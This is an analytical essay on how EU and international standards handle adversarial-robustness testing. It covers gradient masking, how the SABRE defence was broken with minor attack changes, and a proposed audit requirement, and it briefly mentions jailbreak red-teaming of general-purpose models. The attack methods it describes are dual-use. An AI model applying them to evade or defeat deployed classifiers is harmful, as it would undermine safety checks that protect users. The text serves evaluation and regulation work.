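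Article 13 requires providers to give buyers instructions for use that state the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so buyers also need to know which attack produced it. But the test logs and signed test reports are part of the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities.

### Who carries out the assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment. Article 43 of the EU AI Act determines who carries out the assessment. These duties were due to apply to most systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates.

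| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| The other listed uses, such as education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |

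For most of the listed uses, nobody outside the company has to repeat an attack before the system goes on sale. Biometric systems are the exception, but a provider may choose to assess its own once it can apply harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements.

If an outside body, which the Act calls a notified body, is involved and isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to run adequate tests itself. It can also obtain the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It may therefore have to start with black-box attacks and justify its need for gradients later. It could argue that it needs them to check for gradient masking, because one of the main warning signs is a white-box attack doing worse than a black-box attack, and black-box results alone can't show this.

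### The draft cybersecurity standard

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. They are voluntary, but providers that follow them are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. For the cybersecurity paragraph of Article 15, the relevant document is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations. They held the public enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026.

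The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" that leads to "significantly different and unwanted behaviour" of the AI system. It doesn't say how small the perturbation must be or how to measure it, so a provider has to choose both before anyone can test its claim. The definition helpfully refers to the whole AI system and not just the model, since an attack that fools a classifier may fail once the product has resized or filtered the image.

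CEN and CENELEC define model evasion separately and more broadly, as an attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on certain inputs. This definition does not limit the size of the change to the input, so it could cover a large sticker on a road sign as well as invisible changes to pixels.

The draft has a clause on adversarial testing that is less than two pages long, with parts on general requirements, the choice of relevant attacks, the design and execution of tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. A later clause, less than a page long, sets acceptance criteria for all the kinds of cybersecurity test in the standard, including tests for poisoning and data leaks. The free sample ends partway through the definitions, so the public can read the headings of these clauses but has to buy the draft to read the requirements.

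The introduction, which is free, allows a provider to use an alternative measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider can justify this in its technical documentation. This flexibility could matter a great deal for masking tests. It makes sense for a decision tree, where PGD has no gradient to follow and exact verification is a better method, but it could also cover a provider that finds adaptive attacks too expensive and runs a standard attack instead. For most high-risk systems, the provider would both write the justification and decide whether it is good enough, at least until an authority asks to see it.

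Another principle is that no measure can guarantee protection against every attack, and protection should be proportionate and in line with the state of the art. An auditor could argue that the state of the art in testing defences has included adaptive attacks for years. But the draft has no normative references, so it doesn't make any other document part of its requirements. Any binding detail about attacks therefore has to be in the draft itself.

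### After the enquiry

When the enquiry opened, CEN and CENELEC listed 12 January 2027 as the publication date and recorded the standard as not harmonised. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government, still listed it as under development in July. By then the committee had published EN 18286, a related standard on quality management that covers how a provider organises its work.

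prEN 18282 may skip the formal vote that usually precedes publication. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let drafts go straight to publication after a positive enquiry, which they called an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments made during the enquiry are then held for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a researcher who pointed out in June that the testing clause overlooked gradient masking would not see it corrected until the second edition.

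Even after publication, the standard won't create a presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If CEN and CENELEC keep to the January date, less than 11 months will remain before the duties for most high-risk systems begin.

The standard for the other half of Article 15, on robustness to errors and faults, is further behind. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), told providers to expect it as part 2 of the AI trustworthiness framework series. By July 2026, according to Portail Qualité, part 2 dealt with transparency instead. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, now lists robustness as part 5 and gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026.

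In the meantime, providers have guides such as the one from AESIA in Spain, which is not legally binding. The guide illustrates robustness testing with a system that detects false reports. The tester takes equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly replaces 5% of the words in each report with words from a broad Spanish list, and checks whether the system's answers stay the same.

That is a sensible test for typing errors and unusual vocabulary, but a weak one for attacks. Suppose a report has 200 words, the list has 5,000, and one particular word in one particular place would flip the system's answer. A random variant changes ten words, so it has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including that replacement. After 1,000 variants, the tester has about a 1% chance of finding it. An attacker who tries every one-word replacement will find it within a million queries, and one with gradients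 may need far fewer. AESIA treats protection against attacks mainly as a cybersecurity matter and covers that in a separate guide, so a provider that read only the robustness guide could easily mistake the random test for an adversarial one.

### The ISO/IEC series on neural networks

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC publish the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. The series is voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it. Part 1 is an overview that describes statistical, formal and empirical methods. In December 2023 it became a European technical report, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), which provides information but doesn't set requirements. Tamponi and colleagues call it highly generic.

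Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) explains how to use formal methods to prove robustness. Masked gradients can't distort such a proof, but exact proofs are rarely feasible for large networks.

Part 3, on statistical methods, is the most relevant to attacks. ISO/IEC circulated a draft in December 2025, and a final version is now up for formal approval. The draft requires a developer to specify the perturbations that the network should withstand, set thresholds before the assessment, and justify and document both. This prevents the developer from seeing a poor result and then deciding that it was good enough.

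The subclause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long. It suggests computing the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, and lists FGSM, PGD and an interpretability technique as ways to create the perturbation. The draft does not point out that the measured rate is only a lower bound on the true rate, since any attack may miss adversarial examples. It also doesn't mention gradient masking, adaptive attacks, the number of steps or restarts, or what the attacker knows. Both sentences in the subclause use "can", which in a standard expresses a possibility, not a requirement.

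The choice of attack from the list can greatly change the reported result. For the network with catastrophic overfitting that Gomes tested, a developer who followed the draft could report a misclassification rate of 27% with FGSM or 100% with PGD.

The thresholds make this worse because they let a system pass on the basis of a weak attack. For tests based on a drop in accuracy, the draft states that a system "shall be considered robust" along the tested property if the drop is smaller than the threshold. Suppose a network classifies 90% of clean images correctly and the developer has set a threshold of 20 points. If a weak attack reduces accuracy to 75%, a drop of 15 points, the network passes, even though a stronger attack within the same budget might have reduced it to 10%.

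ISO/IEC also describe several measures that don't involve an attack. One is the entropy of the network's predicted probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is low when the network is confident. The draft treats low entropy across all predictions as a sign of greater robustness, but saturated networks also have very low entropy. With logits of 200 and 0, as in the earlier example of saturation, the entropy is practically zero. Dividing the logits by 100 raises it to about 0.53 bits, although the network is exactly as robust as before.

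Another method estimates the probability that a random permitted change will alter the label. If that probability is below a critical value, the system again counts as robust. This works well for sensor noise, but an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. If adversarial examples make up one in ten million of the permitted changes and the critical value is one in a million, the system passes even though a gradient attack might find one within seconds.

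A third method estimates how steeply the network's output can change near an input, and uses that to estimate the smallest change to the input that could alter the network's decision. It relies on the same kind of statistics as the CLEVER score, which Goodfellow caused to overestimate robustness by putting a staircase function in front of an undefended network. The draft recommends using such estimates only to compare models, not to judge a single model. That advice is sound, but comparisons can also mislead. If a developer compared Goodfellow's network with and without the staircase, the version with it would seem far more robust.

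The draft also recommends retesting a network after a developer changes its numerical precision to fit particular hardware. This is useful because rounding can change how the network behaves. However, rounding the values passed between layers also blocks ordinary gradient attacks. A developer who repeats the same PGD test on the rounded network may see its accuracy under attack rise and conclude that the change made it safer.

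### Guidance on threats and attacks

In October 2026, ISO/IEC published a broader international document, ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*. It gives guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating threats to AI systems throughout their life. Like the 24029 series, it is voluntary.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a free taxonomy of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It is closer to the research literature than the ISO/IEC draft, and it advises developers to evaluate defences against strong adaptive attacks. Following it is voluntary, but an auditor can still use it in negotiations with a provider, since it is easier to ask for an adaptive attack by citing a government institute's recommendation than by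 citing only a few conference papers.

### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to conduct and document adversarial testing.

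"Adversarial testing" has a wider meaning here, mainly red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get a model to behave dangerously. It doesn't require a perturbation budget. The Act doesn't prescribe any particular attack or level of effort, and it doesn't require a notified body to approve these models before release. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail, including a commitment to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. Tamponi and colleagues object that the Code, too, doesn't specify clearly enough what robustness means or how to assess it.

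California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 instead requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties. They must also report to what extent outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. The law lets developers choose the technical tests. If a developer commits in its framework only to trying a fixed set of 600 jailbreak prompts, it meets that commitment by running them, even if an attacker who adapted the prompts would succeed within an hour.

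The European rule gives an auditor slightly stronger grounds to object, because "state of the art" refers to a standard outside the company. An auditor could argue that a fixed set of prompts no longer meets it. In California, an auditor who found the same weakness could show that the framework was poor, but not that a developer who ran the promised tests had broken it.

### Are the standards too vague?

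Tamponi and colleagues argue that the European approach leaves robustness underspecified at every level. Article 15 sets general aims and leaves the details to standards. Those standards are mostly "horizontal", meaning that each one has to cover every sector and type of system. Providers are left to set their own tests, metrics and thresholds, which invites arbitrary choices and superficial compliance.

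Two published studies tested the robustness of networks that detect disease in medical images. The first network looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack, at three strengths each. The second looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones, without any attack. Both choices were reasonable, because the first team was worried about tampering and the second about differences between patients. But a standard that asked only for "a robustness test" would accept either test for either network.

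According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission's instructions conflict. The Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures, and at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them. In a report, its research centre called for only a few horizontal requirements, but said these should be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

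This criticism is convincing where the right test depends on the product, since no single perturbation budget could suit tissue slides, malware and job applications. It is less convincing when applied to checking whether an attack worked. A saturated network makes PGD fail for the same reason in a hospital as in a bank, and evaluators in both places can compare the result with a black-box attack or check that robust accuracy doesn't rise with a larger budget. A horizontal standard could describe such checks in detail without referring to any sector. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods omits them, and sector-specific standards written in the same style could do the same. Tamponi and colleagues wrote six months before prEN 18282 went out for enquiry, so their criticism doesn't consider its testing clauses.

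One proposal is to keep the horizontal standards for shared principles and terms, and add standards for each domain that list the likely perturbations. A public repository would collect recommended tests and benchmarks, and providers could propose new ones between official updates. Faster updates would help. The European standards were originally due by 30 April 2025, and an attack that was strong when a committee began its draft may be weak by the time the standard appears.

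But providers also benefit from tests that their own products pass, so a repository that accepted their proposed attacks without checking them could fill up with weak ones, each with an official-looking recommendation. Its managers could reduce that risk by running every proposed attack on a few defences that other researchers have already broken, and rejecting any attack that fails to break them.

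## Should audits and conformity assessments require masking tests?

Neither the AI Act nor the ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods requires a provider to show that its attack could have worked. The argument for adding such a requirement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A failed attack supports a robustness claim only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a vulnerable model.
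2. Masking has often made attacks fail against vulnerable models.
3. Tests catch many of these failures at modest cost.
4. An assessor should therefore not count a failed attack as evidence unless the provider has run such tests.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Suppose an assessor thinks a model is equally likely to be robust or vulnerable, and the attack always fails against robust models. If the attack also fails against 95% of vulnerable models, its failure raises the probability that this model is robust from 50% to only 51%. If it fails against just 5% of vulnerable models, the probability rises to 95%.

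Zimmermann and colleagues also argue that people should assume a defence is not robust until a sound evaluation shows otherwise, so a critic should only need to find a flaw in the evaluation. By custom, the critic has to break the defence itself. Regulators have a practical reason to agree with the paper, because they would otherwise have to break every product whose evaluation they doubted. The assumption doesn't apply to claims that rest on a proof, such as those based on the worst-case calculation for boosted stumps.

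Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. Seven of the nine conference defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018 had obfuscated gradients, and the problem persists. SABRE, which processes each image before passing it to an adversarially trained network, appeared at a leading security conference in 2024. Its designers reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, reduced SABRE's accuracy to 0% by changing one line of code. The designers then released three revised versions, and he broke each with another tiny change.

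| Version of SABRE | Why PGD failed | Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The attack code replaced a usable gradient with a poor estimate | Use the real gradient | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a slope that pointed the wrong way | Replace that slope using BPDA | 0%, on a copy that Carlini trained |
| Third | A different rounding step made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding during the attack | 0% |
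| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

Carlini calls all of this gradient masking. Under the narrower definition, the first version did not mask its gradients, because they were usable but the attack code discarded them. An assessor should care about both kinds of failure, so a requirement should cover whether the attack worked properly as well as whether the model masks its gradients.

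Masking also occurs in models that nobody built as a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that read marks on ballots. In two of the designs, the networks classified marks with such high confidence that gradients rounded to zero during the attack. In a third, Auto-PGD's results did not consistently rise or fall as the perturbation budget grew. The paper traces the problem to limited numerical precision and fixes it with a modified difference of logits ratio loss.

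These cases don't show how common masking is in products. Researchers tend to pick new defences that look suspicious, which raises the rate of masking they find. In Croce and Hein's broader sample of 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of 13 models (27%) by more than ten points, and not all of those gaps were due to masking. Even a rate of 27% would be high enough to justify a check that takes little effort.

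The third premise is true of some tests and doubtful for others. SABRE's published tables contained several warning signs that readers could have noticed without running the model. The paper reported 92.66% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture grey. It also reported that accuracy on a set of speech recordings rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20-step PGD. Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist of good practice and a screenshot of the paper, and it explained why both results were suspicious. He had told it which figure or paragraph to look at, so this doesn't show that a language model would find such errors unaided. But the conference's reviewers missed them or let them pass, and an assessor with a short list of impossible results could have caught them in minutes.

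More thorough tests require more resources and still miss cases. The binarization test flagged 11 of 13 flawed evaluations, and a network with injected noise reportedly passed all five standard checks. This evidence supports requiring masking tests, but not trusting a model because it passed them.

The conclusion is slightly too strong as worded, since an untested attack that fails is still weak evidence of robustness. But a provider that chooses its own attack can produce as much of this evidence as it likes, so a certificate should not be based on it. A provider that leaves out the tests should lose the robustness claim, but the omission should not lead to a finding that the product is unsafe. When Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, they similarly judged whether each evaluation was adequate and left open whether some of the techniques might still improve robustness.

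### What a flag or a pass means

How far an assessor should trust a masking check depends on three rates. Let $\pi$ be the share of robustness claims that rest on masking, $d$ the share of those claims that the check flags, and $f$ the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake. Then

$$P(\text{masking}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f},$$

$$P(\text{masking}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

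Suppose that 700 of 1,000 robustness claims rest on gradient masking, and that a masking test flags 80% of these and 10% of the 300 sound claims. The test flags 560 claims correctly and 30 wrongly, so about 95% of the flagged claims rest on masking. Of the 410 claims that pass, 140 (34%) rest on masking.

These inputs are invented, and the results change a great deal with them.

| Claims that rest on masking | Masked claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Flagged claims that rest on masking | Passed claims that rest on masking |
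|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 10% | 95% | 34% |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 70% | 95% | 10% | 96% | 11% |
| 70% | 50% | 10% | 92% | 56% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| 70% | 80% | 30% | 86% | 40% |

If masking is rare, more than half of the flags may be false alarms, so a rule that automatically failed every flagged model would reject many sound ones. If masking is common, flags are reliable, but a model that passes may well have masked gradients. The detection rate also differs from the share of flags that are correct, which at 80% detection ranges from 47% to 95% in the table, depending mainly on how common masking is.

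The binarization test provides the closest thing to measured error rates. It flagged 11 of 13 flawed evaluations and 4 of the 13 stronger attacks that replaced them. If those four were all false alarms and 70% of claims were flawed, 87% of flagged claims and 34% of passed claims would be flawed. But the sample is tiny, some of the faults were programming errors rather than masking, and the four attacks may have been too weak, in which case the test was right to flag them.

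A second check helps only if it catches masking that the first missed. With the original inputs, if the second check had the same rates as the first and its errors were independent, 10% of the claims that passed both would rest on masking. If it caught only 20% of the masked claims that the first missed, the figure would be 32%. FGSM and PGD use the same gradient and often fail together, so a requirement should combine checks that work in different ways, such as a gradient attack and an attack that uses only the model's outputs.

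### Objections to a requirement

Providers have a strong reason to design models that pass. According to Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, breaching a provider's duties under the AI Act can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider could retrain a model with new random seeds until one version passes. If each masked version has an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one of five will pass 67% of the time. If every provider did this, 61% of the claims that pass would rest on masking, up from 34%. Auditors could reduce this problem by requiring providers to log every attempt, or by drawing new test images and planting new adversarial examples after the provider has frozen the version. SABRE's changing code shows why the version has to stay frozen. Its designers told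 Carlini at one point that their original experiments included the rounding step, and at another that they did not.

Providers may also treat the tests as a form to fill in. An appendix to a later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through Carlini and colleagues' checklist item by item. Under the item on stating a precise threat model, the appendix states that the defence has no detector or denoiser and does not mask its gradients, but gives no perturbation budget. Under the item on clean accuracy, the answer is "We reported." The paper includes several kinds of attack, including a random search, so its evaluation may well be better than these answers suggest. But an assessor who received only the answers couldn't tell, so assessors should ask for figures, logs and attacked images instead of declarations.

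Carlini and colleagues, who designed the checklist, are wary of such uses. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation and warn that following them blindly will probably do more harm than good. They included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several broken evaluations, and some items may not apply to a given defence. This is a good argument against turning the checklist into law, but the law could still require providers to show, by whatever method suits the model, that their attack worked.

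Any fixed list of tests will also go out of date. Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months, while a standard takes years to revise. The list of attacks could be kept outside the standard's main text, where it can change faster. AttackBench shows this is feasible, because Cinà and colleagues can add a new attack to its ranking without rerunning the old ones. Someone would still have to decide when a new attack becomes compulsory and how long existing certificates remain valid.

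Requiring PGD would be pointless for models without useful gradients, so the rule can require exact verification or a gradient-free attack for them instead. prEN 18282 already lets providers justify alternative measures. A provider with a masked network might claim this exception too, so anyone using it should have to prove robustness or show that their alternative attack finds adversarial examples when they exist.

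A more basic objection is that an attacker may not use small pixel changes. Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench against five kinds of change, including other distance measures and spatial distortions. On average, the models' lowest accuracy was 23.5 points below their accuracy under the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack. Talluri's abstract describes the 23.5 points as a different gap, so the figure needs some caution. A model could pass every masking test at 8/255 and still fail when someone rotates the picture. Masking tests can't correct a badly chosen threat model, but they can be used with a better one. They also don't belong in every assessment. Tamponi and colleagues say that protection against attacks is crucial for self-driving cars but may not matter for an epidemiologist's forecasts of how a virus will spread.

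The cost would fall hardest on small firms. The binarization study used about 190 GPU hours per defence, including the research needed to develop the test. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, that is $380. An adaptive attack that took a specialist ten days at an assumed $1,000 a day would cost $10,000, so skilled labour is the main expense. A small firm could avoid some of the cost by using a published model that others have already attacked or, where the law allows, by not claiming adversarial robustness. Several practitioners surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues wanted audit requirements to depend on risk, and one warned against "over-burdening low risk systems". A regulator could require an outside attacker only for higher-risk products.

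Buyers may also read a pass as proof. Even researchers overstate what a checklist can do. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* describes Carlini and colleagues' list as actions that "ensure proper evaluation", although they warn against reading it that way. If a third of passed claims can rest on masking, as in the first row of the table, a certificate with only the words "tested for gradient masking" could leave buyers worse informed than no certificate. This is a reason to control the certificate's wording, and would be a reason to drop the requirement only if nobody enforced that wording.

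### Four ways to write the rule

A regulator who accepts the case for a requirement still has to decide how much to prescribe.

| Design | Comparability | Obsolescence | Cost | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name particular tests | High, if the rule also fixes the software and settings | Fast | Low and predictable | Easy, because providers know the tests in advance |
| Require evidence that the attack was adequate | Moderate, because attacks differ but reports cover the same points | Slow | Moderate to high, mostly for skilled labour | Harder, if someone independent checks the evidence |
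| Require disclosure only | Low | Slow | Low | Easy, because a provider can disclose a weak attack and keep its claim |
| Leave the choice to the auditor | Low | Slow, if auditors keep up with research | Varies with the auditor | Easy if the provider assesses itself, harder otherwise |

Naming tests has an advantage in European law. Tamponi and colleagues report that the procedure for approving harmonised standards includes a check for mandatory parts that leave no room for arbitrary choices. "Run AutoAttack" isn't precise enough to meet that criterion, because versions of Auto-PGD from different libraries vary widely in strength. The rule would have to name the software and settings as well. Even then, the test might not suit the product. For example, the ballot readers choose between two answers, but the standard ratio of logit gaps needs at least three classes.

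Named tests work better as a minimum. *GPromptShield* (2026) uses one such test for networks that classify items by the links between them, such as scientific papers that cite each other. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 defences for these networks into categories and wrote adaptive attacks against a representative of each. They saved the roughly 2,700 altered graphs that resulted so that anyone can test a new defence on them. A defence that fails on these graphs is not robust, but one that passes has only resisted attacks designed for other defences, not attacks aimed at its own weak points.

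Owotogbe and colleagues favour the second design. They reviewed 74 publications, drew up 43 requirements for robustness audits and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. They concluded that standards should define what a provider needs to substantiate a claim, including minimum evidence and disclosure of access, rather than mandate "a single test, metric, or threshold". Assessors could then adapt the methods to each product if they justified their choices.

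The survey is weaker support for this than it appears. 78% of respondents agreed that audits should use standardised tools and 83% that they should use standardised metrics, but those answers would also fit the first design. Some respondents cautioned against requiring identical methods everywhere, mainly in written comments. More than half of the respondents were under 25, and about four in five had at most three years' experience of robustness assessment. The survey measured whether people liked the requirements, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether using them improves audits or helps different auditors reach the same conclusion.

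The better argument for the second design is that it deals directly with the first premise by requiring providers to show that the attack could have succeeded. It also doesn't need rewriting whenever someone invents a new attack. Its weakness is that a provider could design an easy test for its own attack. The binarization test partly addresses this, because its comparison with a random search reveals when a test is too easy.

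Disclosure takes little effort and helps expert readers. Kang and Baek, for example, argue that their spiking detector's gradients are informative, but say they have not yet run query attacks or the full AutoAttack package. A specialist can give the argument less weight for that reason. A hospital buying a scanner probably can't, and a provider that discloses a weak attack can still advertise the high accuracy it measured. Any of the other designs should include disclosure, but disclosure alone isn't enough.

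Letting auditors choose the tests makes the best use of their expertise, since good adaptive attacks depend on judgement. But most high-risk systems under the AI Act will have no outside auditor before they go on sale, so the provider would decide which tests its own system had to pass.

The most workable rule would probably require evidence that the attack was adequate, including results from at least a short list of named tests that take little compute, and full disclosure of the settings. Horizontal standards could contain this rule and leave threat models to sector-specific standards.

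### A sample requirement

The following draft applies when a provider claims that a system resists adversarial examples and supports the claim with failed attacks.

1. Before testing, the provider shall fix the version of the system, record a hash of it, and state what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The provider shall state the perturbation budget and distance measure and explain why they suit the system's intended use.
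2. For every attack, the provider shall report the search budget (steps, restarts, gradient samples and queries), the loss, the step size, the software version, and the number of test images. The provider shall also report every attempt, including earlier versions of the system that failed.
3. The provider shall double each part of the search budget separately and then all parts together. If any doubling lowers robust accuracy by more than one percentage point, the provider shall keep doubling or state that the attack has not converged.
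4. The provider shall show that the attack finds adversarial examples known to exist in a modified copy of the system that keeps the defence. The attack shall find them for at least 95% of images and succeed clearly more often than a random search of similar effort. The provider shall also attack the original system with a perturbation budget large enough to make every input identical, and compare a gradient attack with a black-box attack, image by image.
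5. A person who did not develop the defence shall design an attack for it, with access to its code and weights. The report shall give the hours spent and describe the approaches that failed. A separate program shall check that each successful image stays within the perturbation budget and fools the original system.
6. If the system has no useful gradients, the provider may use exact verification or an attack that needs no gradients. Clause 4 applies to the substitute attack, except for the comparison with a gradient attack. A zero gradient shall not count as evidence of robustness. Clauses 3 to 5 do not apply to any part of the claim that a proof covers.
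7. The provider shall repeat the affected tests after retraining the model, changing its numerical precision or input processing, or learning of a relevant new attack. If anyone finds a lower robust accuracy within the stated threat model, the lower figure shall replace the old one.

The thresholds are matters of judgement. Even some attacks that broke defences scored below 95% in the binarization test, so a provider that falls below this threshold should be able to explain why and submit other evidence. The one-percentage-point threshold in clause 3 equals ten images out of 1,000. It is easy to check but could hide a slow decline over many doublings, so the report should include the whole curve.

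Several clauses in the draft would have stopped SABRE's original claim. The large-budget test in clause 4 would have exposed the 92.66% accuracy at 0.5, and clause 5 would have required the adaptive attack that SABRE's designers never ran. Clause 1 would have made them restart the assessment each time they replaced the code after a break. The draft would do less against a defence whose weaknesses both the provider and the outside attacker overlooked.

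Clause 5 is the most expensive and needs the most access. An outside assessor who can't obtain the code or weights should report that and limit the claim to attackers with the same access. For lower-risk systems, a regulator could accept an attacker from another team within the company. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly propose that when resources are limited, a smaller audit should lead to a narrower conclusion.

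After a pass, the certificate could use this wording, with the figures changed to fit:

> Version 4.2 of this system was 52% accurate on 1,000 test images under the attacks listed in the annex. The attacker had full access to the system and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The main attack also found known adversarial examples in a modified copy of the system. A stronger attack may reduce the accuracy further.

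The certificate should not describe the system as "robust", "free of gradient masking" or "secure against adversarial attacks", because the tests can't establish any of these. If a proof covers part of the claim, the certificate can include the proven accuracy as a lower bound.

It could also state how much assurance the assessment provides. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that auditors in other industries give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance, with "reasonable" implying more confidence, and that explicit levels help readers see which assumptions remain untested. A robustness scheme could use "limited" when the provider ran all the tests itself and "reasonable" when an independent attacker carried out clause 5. Two certificates might report the same 52% accuracy, but a buyer would have more reason to rely on the one with reasonable assurance.
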